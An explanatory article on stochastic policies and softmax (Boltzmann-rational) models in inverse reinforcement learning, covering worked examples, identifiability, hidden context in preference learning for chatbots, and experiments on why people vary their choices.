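# Stochastic policies as models of agent behaviour for inferring values

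## Inferring what an agent values from what it does

A stochastic policy is a rule that gives, for every situation an agent can face, a probability for each action available there. Economists, psychologists and computer scientists use such rules to describe how people, animals and machines behave, often to infer what an agent values from what it does. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, lists some typical cases: a labour economist watches workers choose between job offers, a marketing analyst has a log of coupon redemptions, a health economist wants to know how physicians trade risk against benefit, and an engineer records expert pilots and drivers. Each wants to learn the rewards behind the choices but has data only on the situations and the choices themselves.

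Machine learning researchers call this problem inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward is known, and a program learns by trial and error how to collect as much of it as it can. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning*, relate the inverse problem to revealed preference in economics, though work on preferences typically looks at single decisions, while inverse reinforcement learning deals with sequences of them. Part of the interest comes from AI safety, because it is very hard to write by hand a reward for, say, politeness that a system cannot maximise in some unintended way. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has proposed inverse reinforcement learning as a way for machines to learn human values, as Steinhardt and Evans recount in a post on the AI Alignment Forum.

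To infer what an agent values from its behaviour, an observer needs a behavioural model, which is an assumption about how values turn into actions. Someone who orders noodles every day may love noodles or may habitually order what she hates, and an observer can tell which only by assuming something about how she chooses. Most researchers assume that the agent chooses well, with some randomness.

### States, rewards and Q-values

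Suppose Ana, an office worker, is at her desk at noon. Her situation is a *state*, and she has three *actions*: walk to a noodle bar, buy a sandwich downstairs, or skip lunch. A *reward function* assigns a number to each action in each state, representing what Ana gains immediately. The walk is a nuisance worth −0.7, but eating the noodles one step later is worth 3. The sandwich is worth 1 immediately, and skipping lunch is worth 0. Nothing else that day matters to her.

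Rewards that come later usually count for less. The *discount factor*, γ, is the weight between 0 and 1 on a reward one step later; let it be 0.9. The *Q-value* of an action is the expected discounted total of rewards that follows from taking it first. It is −0.7 + 0.9 × 3 = 2 for the walk, 1 for the sandwich and 0 for skipping lunch. The walk has the highest Q-value despite having the worst immediate reward, so an observer who sees Ana set off should not conclude that she likes walking. Much of the difficulty of inverse reinforcement learning arises because actions reflect Q-values, which combine what an agent enjoys now with what it expects later.

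The *value function* gives the expected discounted total of future rewards from a state, without fixing the first action. If Ana always does what is best for her, the value of being at her desk at noon is 2. The *advantage* of an action is its Q-value minus the value of the state. Here the advantage is 0 for the noodles, −1 for the sandwich and −2 for going hungry.

A *policy* gives the probability of each action in each state. It is deterministic if one action in each state has probability 1, and stochastic otherwise. In the standard theory, an agent that only wants reward does not need a stochastic policy. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) restates the textbook result that there is always an optimal policy that is deterministic. It adds that the agent will typically use just one action in each state. For example, if noodles give Ana the most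 reward, under this theory she would eat them every day.

### From values to probabilities

The usual way to make Ana less predictable is the *softmax rule*, on which the probability of an action is proportional to the exponential of its value:

π(a | s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(β Q(s, b))

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the agent takes action a in state s, and the sum runs over all actions b available in s. The *inverse temperature*, β, sets how strongly the agent favours actions with higher value.

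With β = 1, Ana's Q-values of 2, 1 and 0 become exp(2) ≈ 7.39, exp(1) ≈ 2.72 and exp(0) = 1. Dividing each by their total, 11.11, gives probabilities of about 0.665 for noodles, 0.245 for a sandwich and 0.090 for nothing. At β = 0, each option would have a probability of one third, regardless of its Q-value. At β = 5, she would choose noodles more than 99 per cent of the time, almost like the deterministic agent.

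In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) write the rule with advantages instead of Q-values. The probabilities are the same, because subtracting the same number from every option's Q-value multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same factor. They call the policy *Boltzmann-rational* when, as in Ana's case, the Q-values are those of an agent that will choose optimally from the next step on.

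The softmax rule assumes that Ana makes mistakes, and that she makes serious ones less often than minor ones. A model in which she errs at random one day in three, then picks either of the other options with equal chance, would also be stochastic, but it would predict far more missed lunches. Most people nonetheless use softmax, and Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, calls it the default model of stochastic choice in reinforcement learning. Choosing it over other stochastic rules still needs a separate argument.

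### Running the model backwards

Baker and colleagues (2009), who study how people understand one another's actions, compare inferring values from actions with vision. Computer graphics produces an image from a scene, and vision recovers the scene from the image. Similarly, planning produces actions from values, and an observer has to recover the values from the actions. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, describe an observer who starts with a prior distribution over what the agent might want and inverts a model of decision-making to get a posterior distribution.

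In practice the observer first assumes some reward function R and works out how an agent with that reward would plan, which yields Q-values. The softmax rule turns these into action probabilities. The observer then checks how probable the recorded actions are under that policy, does the same for other candidate rewards, and shifts belief towards those that made the record more likely. In symbols, for a record of states s₁, s₂, … and the actions a₁, a₂, … taken in them,

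P(R | record) ∝ P(R) × π_R(a₁ | s₁) × π_R(a₂ | s₂) × …

where P(R) is the prior and π_R is the policy of an agent with reward R. The product of action probabilities is the *likelihood*.

Suppose the observer has two hypotheses about Ana. Under the first, her Q-values are 2, 1 and 0, as above. Under the second, she prefers the sandwich, so the first two values are swapped. Each hypothesis starts with a probability of one half. Over three days Ana chooses noodles, noodles and a sandwich. The probability of these choices is 0.665 × 0.665 × 0.245, or about 0.108, under the first hypothesis and 0.245 × 0.245 × 0.665, or about 0.040, under the second. The sandwich is evidence against the first hypothesis but does not rule it out, and by Bayes' rule its probability is now 0.73.

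A deterministic model cannot do this. If Ana always takes the best option, a single sandwich choice has probability 0 under the first hypothesis, and a single noodle choice has probability 0 under the second. Both products are then 0, and the observer must reject both hypotheses. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call this "statistical degeneracy". People in the same observed state typically make different choices, and a model with a single optimal action cannot explain that. So one motive for stochastic policies is that, without them, real data would rule out every hypothesis under consideration.

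Multiplying the probabilities together also relies on assumptions about the agent. Ramachandran and Amir (2007) set out this form of the method in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They assume that the agent is trying to maximise its total reward, and so is not experimenting in order to learn, and that its policy stays the same over time. If Ana had the sandwich because she was tired of noodles after two days, her choice depended on her earlier lunches, and the product is wrong unless the state includes them.

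### When more data does not help

After three lunches the observer is only 73 per cent sure, because there is so little data. Each further noodle day multiplies the odds in favour of the first hypothesis by about 2.7, and each sandwich day divides them by the same number. After a hundred lunches in the proportions that the first hypothesis predicts, there would be almost no doubt left.

In a third hypothesis, Ana has the same tastes in food as in the first, but she also gets a reward of 10 for being in the office at noon, whatever she does about lunch. Her Q-values are now 12, 11 and 10. The softmax probabilities are still 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, so every possible record of her choices is exactly as likely on the third hypothesis as on the first, and observing more lunches cannot help the observer tell the two apart.

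A reward function is *identifiable* if unlimited data would determine it uniquely, and *partially identifiable* if unlimited data would only narrow it to a set of candidates. These properties depend on the behavioural model and the kind of data, not on the observer's skill. Ramachandran and Amir give an example in which an agent keeps returning to one state. From there, its preferred action leads back to the same state with probability 0.4 and to each of two others with probability 0.3. The agent may like the state it returns to, or it may like one of the other two and return because that is how to reach it. A complete list of its optimal actions is consistent with all three explanations.

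Whether this is a problem depends on what the reward is for, as Skalse and colleagues point out. If every remaining candidate leads to the same decision, the observer can pick any of them. Someone who only wants to know how many portions of noodles to cook for Ana does not need to know how she feels about the office. If the aim is only to copy an agent's behaviour, the observer can leave out rewards and learn the policy directly, which researchers call imitation learning.

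Two rewards that make the same predictions about every lunch Ana has had can give opposite predictions and advice when her circumstances change. Suppose her employer offers her the chance to work from home, where her noon break would be worth 5. If the first hypothesis is right, a noon break at the office is worth 2 to her, and she should work from home. If the third is right, it is worth 12, and she should stay at the office.

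Robert Lucas raised this worry in economics in the 1970s. He argued that people's decision rules change when the rules of the economy do, so a summary of past behaviour is a poor guide to the effects of a new policy. Cao and colleagues apply the point to inverse reinforcement learning, where finding some reward that fits is often not enough, because only the specific rewards that agents face support valid predictions in a changed environment. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, which has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars. The tax had hardly varied, so past data could not show the effect of a cut. Gillingham and colleagues instead estimated what Danish car owners want and simulated their choices under other tax rates. In the simulations, a lower tax on new cars together with a higher tax on fuel left most citizens better off, raised more revenue and reduced emissions.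 Such a result can be very useful, but it is only as good as the estimated preferences, and the behaviour of Danes under the old tax could not by itself confirm that those estimates were right.

Skalse and colleagues consider rewards that depend on the state an action leads to, and a new environment in which actions have different consequences than before. They prove that, for wide classes of data, a reward can fit all the data from the old environment and still take any values for the actions whose consequences have changed.

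A model that predicts behaviour well can be wrong about values even when nothing has changed. Steinhardt and Evans imagine a person who does a boring task for 99 days in order to reach an important goal on day 100. A system that infers that this person enjoys boring tasks will predict correctly 99 per cent of the time. The hundredth day would in principle expose the error, so this is not a failure of identifiability. But a learning algorithm that optimises only for predictive accuracy loses little by getting one day in a hundred wrong, and a slightly faulty model of the long-term plan could easily score worse than a model in which the person enjoys boring tasks. In another of their cases, a person walks to a café that has already closed. An observer who assumes that the person knew it was closed will infer that they like walking.

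### From optimal to noisy agents

Cao and colleagues trace the inverse problem to Rudolf Kalman, who asked in 1964 whether one could infer a controller's cost function from its behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell gave the first algorithms for the machine learning version in 2000, assuming that the agent follows a deterministic, optimal policy. Many rewards can make the same policy optimal, so their method chooses the reward under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by the widest margin.

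Real demonstrators rarely act perfectly, and two papers soon replaced perfect agents with noisy ones. Ramachandran and Amir introduced the Bayesian method described above, with a softmax over optimal Q-values and a parameter for how far the observer trusts the expert to choose well. They showed that Ng and Russell's algorithm is a special case of this method, returning the most probable reward under one particular prior when the expert is optimal and the whole policy is known. They also tested the two methods on two kinds of good but imperfect simulated agent, one that had stopped learning a little short of the optimal policy and one that planned only a limited number of steps ahead. The Bayesian method recovered rewards closer to the true ones. This is mildly encouraging, since neither agent was designed to choose by the softmax rule.

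A year later, *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) applied the exponential to whole paths instead of single actions, so that a route's probability rises exponentially with its total reward. Suppose three equally good roads lead to the same place and two of them share their first stretch. An action-by-action model gives the separate road a probability of one half and the other two a quarter each, while the path model gives each road a third. Ziebart and colleagues fitted their model to GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, covering more than 100,000 miles. On held-out trips, the model's most likely route shared 79 per cent of its distance with the route the driver took, against 77 per cent for the action-by-action model and 72 per cent for a model that picked the fastest route. Most of the gain over the fastest route came from learning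 what drivers care about, and the form of the noise added a point or two.

Applications of this approach have since become much larger. The largest published one that Rawat and Rust know of is a Google Maps model of travellers' route preferences, which has 360 million parameters and is based on 110 million trips. The assumptions about behaviour have changed much less. Skalse and Abate identify three standard models: optimality, Boltzmann rationality, and a variant of Boltzmann rationality in which the agent's plans allow for its own future randomness. They write that all three essentially amount to assuming that the agent is noisily optimal, and that data from real people differ observably from data synthesised on these assumptions.

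## What the randomness in a policy can stand for

If Ana's Q-values really are 2, 1 and 0, choosing lunch by the softmax rule with β = 1 gives her an average value of 0.665 × 2 + 0.245 × 1, or about 1.58, while eating noodles every day would give her 2. In any decision problem where the agent sees the whole state, a stochastic policy can't do better than the best deterministic one, because its value is a weighted average of the values of deterministic policies, as Pitis notes. But Ana's record of lunches is mixed, so no deterministic policy fits it.

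Exact ties would let an optimal agent vary her choices, but the observer would then learn nothing from how often she makes each one. If noodles and sandwiches are equally good to Ana, any mix is optimal, whether she eats sandwiches at one lunch in a hundred or at ninety. Economists prefer another solution, described by Rawat and Rust, in which the state also includes shocks to the agent's preferences that the agent observes and the researcher does not. The agent still follows a deterministic rule, taking whatever is best given the visible state and the shocks, so her choices look random only to the researcher.

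The probabilities in a policy could stand for hidden shocks or for several other things. What an observer may conclude about the agent's values depends on which of these the probabilities represent.

### Agents that randomise

The most familiar possibility is noisy evaluation, in which Ana's values are stable but each noon she misjudges them a little and picks whatever seems best. Small differences are easier to get wrong than large ones, which fits the softmax rule. Psychologists have found that people sometimes choose differently when they face the same options again.

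An agent can misjudge its options without being careless, because finding out what it wants takes effort. Rawat and Rust describe a model by Matejka and McKay (2015) in which the agent first decides how much to learn about its options and then chooses. When entropy is used to measure the effort of getting information, the best strategy leads to softmax choice. Such an agent sometimes takes the worse option because checking more carefully would have taken more effort than it was worth.

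An agent may also randomise because it is still learning. Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates Q-values by trial and error, is only guaranteed to find the right ones if it keeps trying every action in every state. A common way to do this is to follow an ε-greedy policy, which takes the action that currently looks best with probability 1 − ε and otherwise picks one of the others at random. With two actions and ε = 0.3, the agent takes the better-looking one 70 per cent of the time, however much better it looks. This is why Ramachandran and Amir had to assume that their expert was no longer experimenting.

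An agent may also randomise because it cannot see or remember enough. Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan, in *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes*, give an example that amounts to two rooms that look identical. In each room, one action gives a reward of 1 and moves the agent to the other room, while the other gives a reward of −1 and leaves the agent where it is. The two actions swap roles between the rooms. An agent that always takes the same action gains 1 at most once and then loses 1 at every step, for a total of at best −8 with γ = 0.9. Tossing a fair coin at each step gives an expected total of 0, so a stochastic policy is strictly better here than any deterministic policy without memory. Alternating between the actions gives at least 8, but the agent must remember its last action. An agent that could tell the rooms apart would get 10.

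Suppose an observer who can tell the rooms apart watches the coin-tossing agent. The agent takes both actions equally often in both rooms, so an observer using the softmax rule would infer that the actions are equally valuable. But their values differ by 2 in each room. The agent chooses randomly because it doesn't know which room it is in, not because it is indifferent.

Finally, an agent might want to vary its choices. In *Bob and Alice Go to a Bar*, Tolpin and Dobkin (2021) imagine that Alice goes to one bar 55 per cent of the time and to another 45 per cent, because sometimes she wants loud music and a crowd and sometimes she wants to read a book over a drink. A softmax observer would infer that she values the first bar about 0.2 more than the second and often chooses wrongly. Tolpin and Dobkin object that she is not making a mistake, and they propose to treat the probabilities themselves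 as her preference, without using rewards.

They are right that variation need not be error, but the example doesn't establish a taste for randomness. If Alice is in the mood for a crowd on some evenings and for a book on others, her mood is part of the state, and she may be choosing the better bar every time. If she is tired of the bar she went to yesterday, her history is part of the state. One could test this by offering her a fixed timetable with the same 55/45 split. Someone who values variety might be just as happy with it, but someone whose moods vary would not be. Games provide clearer cases of deliberate mixing. A tennis player who always serves to the same side is easy to beat, so she has a reason to be unpredictable.

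### Going left 70 per cent of the time

Suppose an observer at a fork in a path records that walkers turn left 70 per cent of the time. Under the softmax rule with β = 1, the left path's value is higher than the right's by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. Three very different processes could have produced this record.

In the first, a single walker, the coin-flipper, chooses at random each day, going left with probability 0.7. The reward gap of 0.85 is correct for her if she errs exactly as the softmax rule describes and values are measured in units that make β equal to 1. The first condition is an assumption that may be false. If she tosses a weighted coin because she doesn't care which way she goes, the true gap is 0. The second condition is a convention. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) points out that choice frequencies between two options identify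 only the gap in reward divided by the scale of the noise, so a gap of 8.5 with ten times the noise fits the record equally well.

In the second case the walker reacts to weather that the observer has not recorded. She goes left along the river on dry days, which are 70 per cent of all days, and right through the woods when it rains. Suppose the left path is better by 1 on dry days and the right path is better by 10 on wet days. The softmax estimate that the left path is better by 0.85 is then wrong for every day. It also has the wrong sign for the average day, since the left path's average advantage is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 10 = −2.3, and if she had to commit to one path for the whole year she should take the woods. The estimate would be right about the average if the left path's hidden advantage followed a logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve, with the spread that β = 1 implies, but here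 the advantage takes only two values.

In the third case, 70 people always go left and 30 always go right. As *Judging with Confidence* (2025) notes, when everyone's preference is fixed, the choice probability is the share of the population with that preference. Nobody at the fork has a value difference of 0.85, except by coincidence. An observer who reads that figure as a strength of preference is confusing how many people prefer left with how strongly they prefer it.

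Further observations can separate the three cases. Two choices picked at random from the record differ with probability 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42, but this figure can change if the observer compares only choices by the same person or choices on the same day. The table applies when there are many walkers of each kind and the days are far enough apart for the weather to be independent.

| Who is at the fork | Chance that one person's choices on two days differ | Chance that two people's choices on one day differ |
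|---|---|---|
| Coin-flippers | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| People who react to the weather | 0.42 | 0 |
| 70 who always go left and 30 who always go right | 0 | 0.42 |

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove a general version of the comparison between people. They code the two answers to a question as +1 and −1 and assume each person has a stable average answer. The rate at which different people disagree, minus the rate at which people disagree with themselves, then equals half the variance of those averages across the population. For the divided population at the fork, the variance is 0.84, half of which is the 0.42 in the table. Estimating this variance requires repeated choices by the same person, because anonymous answers, however many there are, determine only the overall split.

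Saravanan and colleagues also allow for people who have no preference but must answer anyway. If forty people want to go left and sixty don't mind and split evenly, the record is also 70/30. Letting people abstain would reveal the sixty who don't mind. The proofs assume, however, that a person's repeated answers are independent given her stable tendencies. Someone who remembers her first answer and repeats it to be consistent would seem to have a firmer preference than she has.

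When each person can answer only once, differences in taste can look like randomness. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2024) shows that if half of a population likes something exactly as much as the other half dislikes it, every comparison of two options comes out at 50/50, as if everyone were tossing a fair coin. Offering three options at once can reveal the difference. If diners choose at random between a mild, a medium and a hot curry, a third of them take the medium one. If half the diners gain 2 from each step up in heat and the other half lose 2, the softmax rule with β = 1 predicts that about 12 per cent take it. The paper uses a theorem from econometrics to show that choices among three options identify the whole distribution of tastes, provided that rewards are a weighted sum of known features, the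 options vary enough, and each person chooses by softmax. The observer therefore doesn't need repeated choices from each person, but does have to assume a form for the noise.

The distinction also matters for prediction. In *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, Laidlaw and Dragan (2022) consider a person who walks to work by route A four days running, although route B is shorter. An observer who already knows the reward function and uses a single softmax policy learns nothing from those four days and still predicts route B for the fifth. Laidlaw and Dragan instead assign a probability to every possible policy, rising exponentially with the policy's expected total reward, and update these probabilities after each choice. With this method, the observer soon expects route A. They tested the method on people playing Overcooked, a video game in which two players cook together. It predicted the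 players' moves far better than the single policy did, and about as well as a model trained to imitate large amounts of human play. At least in that game, much of what looked like noise was stable within each player.

### Pooling people and averaging over hidden context

Developers of language models face the third case at the fork on a large scale. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers from a chatbot, and the developers fit a reward model to these comparisons. They usually use the Bradley–Terry model, which is the softmax rule for two options. They then train the chatbot to score well on the reward model, which normally has no information about who made which comparison.

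Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects the comparisons but is missing from the reward model's input. It may be the person's identity, a circumstance such as the day of the week, the criterion the person was told to apply, or a passing error of judgement. They prove that, with unlimited data in which every pair of answers comes up equally often, the fitted rewards rank answers by their *Borda count*. An answer's Borda count is the probability that people prefer it to an alternative, averaged over the alternatives, and it corresponds to a voting rule from the 18th century.

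A Borda count can differ from an average of what people gain. In an example by Siththaranjan and colleagues, a company builds a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its customers have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for poorer students, but the information is vital to the minority. If 80 per cent of users lose 1 from seeing it and the other 20 per cent gain 20, the average user gains 3.2. Yet 80 per cent of the comparisons favour leaving the information out, so the softmax rule assigns leaving it out a reward ln 4, or about 1.4, higher than including it.

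How often this goes wrong depends on the hidden context. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that if it adds the same kind of independent noise to every answer, the fitted rewards still rank answers by their average value under fairly weak conditions. Noisy evaluation can meet this requirement, unlike disagreement about the Pell Grant. They also prove that no method can always recover this ranking from anonymous comparisons. Averages may not be the right target for a divided population, since a chatbot that catered to whoever felt most strongly could be dangerous, and Borda counts give less weight to extreme likes and dislikes. But that doesn't make the fitted reward a measure of what anyone values.

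Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, extend the impossibility result to any continuous model of how people choose. They also give an example in which pooling preferences selects an option that doesn't have the highest average reward. A third of users strongly prefer long summaries, a third strongly prefer short ones, and the rest slightly prefer medium ones. Long and short summaries have the highest average reward, but medium ones win the Borda count. The winner can also depend on how often each option comes up for comparison. Shirali and colleagues estimated rewards for political groups from 1,519 questions in surveys by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. Changing these frequencies could alter the Borda ranking in 306 of the questions, and the top option in 136. They suggest collecting at least two comparisons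 from each person, which makes it possible to estimate how much rewards vary between people and partly correct for that variation.

Another proposal works with anonymous data. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) changes the function minimised in fitting and proves that, under certain assumptions, the new method recovers the ranking by average value. The impossibility results imply that these assumptions exclude some populations, probably including the users in the Pell Grant example. In simulations with artificial personas, the method reduced disagreement with the population's true preferences from 12 to 8 per cent.

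As a remedy, Siththaranjan and colleagues propose *distributional preference learning*, which fits a distribution of possible values to each answer instead of a single number. A wide distribution is a sign that something unseen affects how people judge the answer. They tested the method on a data set in which people had judged half of the comparisons by helpfulness and half by harmlessness, and they did not tell the model which was which. They measured hidden context by the share of the variation in value that the answers themselves account for, where a lower share indicates more hidden context. In one version of the method, this share was 0.89 for the helpfulness data, 0.77 for the harmlessness data, and 0.53 for the two combined.

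An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data preferred a harmful answer to a safe one for 25 per cent of prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving the harmful one. When the researchers instead scored each answer by the bottom end of its distribution, the rate fell to 13 per cent in the best case, and accuracy in judging helpfulness dropped only from 68 to 66 per cent. The method detects hidden context but does not identify it. The comparisons are still anonymous, so a wide distribution could mean that people disagree, that they were applying different criteria, or that each of them was unsure.

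### Uncertainty in the agent or in the observer

Economists who work with hidden shocks would mostly say that the probabilities in a stochastic policy describe what the researcher doesn't know, rather than any intrinsic uncertainty in the agent. On their account, the agent knows what she wants and does it. The walker who reacts to the weather fits this account well. Once the observer adds the weather to the state, the walker's 70/30 policy splits into two deterministic ones, even though she hasn't changed.

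Some agents do act randomly. An ε-greedy program draws a random number before it acts, and a memoryless agent in Singh and colleagues' two rooms may toss a coin. A defender of the economists' reading can answer that the random number is one more thing the observer hasn't seen. This is correct, and it works for any stochastic policy, since we can always add the outcome of the draw to the state. But then no choice data could count against the reading, and we no longer learn much about the agent from it.

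It is more useful to ask whether the hidden factor changes what the agent gains. Rain does, because it makes the woods the better path, but a slip of judgement or a random number does not. An observer can't tell these cases apart from choice frequencies alone, so if she has nothing else, she should treat the probabilities as describing her own knowledge, given the circumstances she has recorded. If the choices still vary as she holds more and more circumstances fixed, that is evidence for randomness in the agent, though she can never be sure she has fixed them all.

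If Ana's softmax choices are errors, her lunches are worth 1.58 on average. If they are perfect responses to hidden shocks that average zero and produce the same probabilities, a formula in Rawat and Rust gives an average of ln(11.11), or about 2.41. The difference is the entropy of her policy, which economists interpret as hidden rewards and many machine learning researchers interpret as a taste for mixing. An assistant that orders noodles for her every day would raise her average from 1.58 to 2 in the first case but cut it from 2.41 to 2 in the second, even though her own choices produce the same record of lunches in both cases.

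## Evidence that people choose variably, and how such choices unfold

The most direct way to find out whether someone's choices vary is to ask her the same question several times. The American psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed measuring sensations this way in the 1920s. Someone who repeatedly compares the same two lights will sometimes call one brighter and sometimes the other, because her attention and sensitivity fluctuate. Thurstone ranked as brighter the light she picked more than half the time. Moscati's *Measuring the Economizing Mind in the 1940s and 1950s* describes how the Harvard researchers Frederick Mosteller and Philip Nogee applied the idea to gambling.

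### Repeating the same gamble

In 1949 Mosteller and Nogee recruited ten Harvard students and five members of the Massachusetts National Guard, and gave each a dollar to play with at the start of every session. A card showed a hand of poker dice and a prize between 2.5 cents and $5.07. Players could decline the gamble or roll five dice, winning the prize if they beat the hand and losing 5 cents if they didn't. They knew the odds and faced the same gambles repeatedly.

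To measure what each prize was worth to each player, Mosteller and Nogee needed gambles that the player liked exactly as much as declining. Indifference can't be observed directly, so they defined it as accepting a gamble half the time. Suppose a player accepts a bet with equal chances of winning 8 cents and losing 5 cents half the time. If losing 5 cents has a utility of −1 and declining has a utility of 0, then winning 8 cents must have a utility of 1. Mosteller and Nogee obtained a utility curve for everyone except one student, whose choices were too erratic. The curves predicted choices among more complicated gambles in the right direction, though less accurately than the researchers had hoped.

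Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, reports that individuals often changed their answers when offered the same choice repeatedly. Eight Harvard students chose between pairs of gambles drawn from a set of five, which ranged from a 7 in 24 chance of $5.00 to an 11 in 24 chance of $4.00. Each student faced each of the ten pairs 20 times over five weekly sessions, with other gambles mixed in to make earlier answers harder to remember. In 78 of the resulting 80 sets of 20 choices, the student picked each gamble at least once. On average, the less popular gamble in a set received 30 per cent of the choices.

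Reversals did not become steadily rarer among Tversky's students as the gap in value between the gambles grew. The expected winnings of neighbouring gambles differed by 6 to 12 cents, and those of the two extremes by 37 cents. The less popular gamble in a pair received 27 per cent of the choices between neighbours, 33 per cent when the gambles were two or three steps apart, and 23 per cent for the extremes. Most of the students took the bigger prize when the odds looked similar and the better odds when they looked different, so they were probably most torn when the difference in odds was intermediate.

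This habit led some students to prefer the gambles in a cycle. One student chose the $5.00 gamble over its neighbour 75 per cent of the time and also favoured the bigger prize at every later step, but chose the $4.00 gamble over the $5.00 one 85 per cent of the time. A softmax rule with a fixed value for each gamble cannot produce such a cycle, because it always favours the option with the higher value. Six of the eight students had cycles, but Tversky had selected the eight from 18 candidates because they showed the pattern in a preliminary session. Later experiments with the same gambles and hundreds of people found very few who repeated it, so the cycles seem to be rare even though variable choices are not.

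Economists had to account for this variability when they compared theories of choice. In *Investigating Generalizations of Expected Utility Theory Using Experimental Data*, Orme and Hey (1994) gave people 100 choices between pairs of gambles on two occasions. They used the answers to compare expected utility theory, on which people choose the gamble with the highest probability-weighted utility, with several more general theories. All of these theories are deterministic, so they assumed that people state their preferences with some random error and fitted each theory together with that error.

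### People who vary their answers on purpose

None of these experiments could show why people changed their answers. Agranov and Ortoleva (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, tried to find out by telling people that a question was about to repeat. In the first part, 80 students in Los Angeles faced ten pairs of gambles several times, with other questions in between and no warning that the pairs would repeat. Later they faced seven of the pairs three times in a row, and were told so beforehand. At the end the researchers paid them for one round chosen at random, so nobody could gain by spreading her bets across rounds.

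When the repetitions of each question were spaced apart, 90 per cent of the students gave different answers to at least one question. When they knew that each question would come up three times in a row, 71 per cent still did. The students could also pay one token, worth 5 cents, to have a computer toss a coin for them in one of the spaced repetitions of each question, and 29 per cent did so at least once.

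Nearly all the variation came from four questions that Agranov and Ortoleva call hard, in which neither gamble is clearly better. In one of them, the first gamble paid 6, 84, 105 or 200 tokens with equal chances, and the second paid 54, 60, 117 or 135. The average payoffs differ by 7.25 tokens, and 48 per cent of the students gave mixed answers when asked the question three times, spaced apart. In another question, one option always paid 17 tokens and the other paid either 17 or 18. Only 6 per cent gave mixed answers to that question, even though the averages differ by just half a token.

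A softmax rule over average payoffs cannot fit both results. Suppose every student has the same β. On the hard question, a 48 per cent chance of mixed answers in three tries means picking the better gamble 80 per cent of the time, since 1 − 0.8³ − 0.2³ = 0.48, which requires a β of about 0.19 per token. With the same β, students would pick the better gamble only 52 per cent of the time when the gap is half a token, and about 75 per cent of them would give mixed answers. Different attitudes to risk would change the numbers for the hard question, but would hardly make half a token matter. Students chose consistently when the gap was half a token because one gamble paid at least as much however the die fell, so there was no trade-off to make.

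Many earlier experiments, including Mosteller and Nogee's, found more reversals when options were closer in value. Agranov and Ortoleva suggest that these experiments mixed up closeness with difficulty, because options close in value also tend to be hard to compare. In their own data, the difference in expected utility poorly predicted who would vary, even after they estimated each student's attitude to risk.

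They conclude that most of the variation was deliberate. Passing moods or errors in reasoning should rarely change a student's answer when the same question is asked three times in a row, because her mood would barely change and she would have no reason to think the question through again. Either could explain the 23 per cent of students who varied only when the repetitions were spaced, but 61 per cent varied both when the repetitions were spaced and when they were consecutive. In a questionnaire afterwards, 79 per cent of those who had changed their answers said they had done so on purpose, typically to hedge or diversify.

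A student who follows expected utility theory can't gain from hedging when only one round counts. But a student might hedge because she is unsure how cautious to be. Suppose she would value one gamble at 10 tokens if she felt bold and 4 if she felt cautious, and the other at 4 if bold and 10 if cautious. If she judges each option by the lower of its two values, each gamble is worth 4 to her. A coin toss between them is worth more than 4 whether she feels bold or cautious, so she prefers it to either gamble.

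Agranov and Ortoleva admit that their argument assumes no new shocks to a person's preferences arrive between consecutive questions that she knows to be identical. If shocks do arrive that quickly, their data do not rule out hidden shocks as the cause. The coin tosses are harder to explain this way, because someone who knows what she wants when she chooses has no reason to pay for a toss, even if her preferences have just changed. Some students may have bought a toss by mistake, since 4 per cent did so when one gamble was at least as good as the other on every roll, but 24 per cent bought a toss for a hard question.

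People also vary their choices when the stakes are larger or the choice isn't a gamble. When Agranov and Ortoleva multiplied the stakes of one question by ten, about half of the participants still varied their answers. In a choice between sums of money at different dates, 34 per cent did, and in a choice about how to divide money between people, 42 per cent did. Agranov and Ortoleva also describe a study by Dwenger and colleagues of university admissions in Germany, where applicants must submit several rankings of universities at the same time, although only one will count. A significant fraction of applicants submitted rankings that contradicted each other, even when they had no strategic reason to.

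Later experiments explicitly let participants randomise. In *Ranges of Randomization* (Agranov and Ortoleva, 2023), participants compared a fixed option with a series of alternatives and could choose to randomise each time. Most participants randomised in most questions, over very wide ranges of value. *Consciously stochastic in preference reversals* (Shi, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) reversed the incentive by making a random choice free and charging a small fee for picking a specific option. Most participants sometimes left the choice to chance. They may have wanted to randomise, or they may have been unable to decide and not thought a decision was worth the fee.

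In *Beyond Noise*, Manghi, Di Cagno and Coricelli (2025) repeated the original design with 109 students in Rome and new gambles. With spaced repetitions, answers varied in 34 per cent of easy cases and 38 per cent of hard ones. When the students knew that the questions would repeat, these figures fell to 20 and 27 per cent. Some of the fall may have occurred because each question came up only three times in this part, compared with four in the spaced part, so answers had fewer chances to differ.

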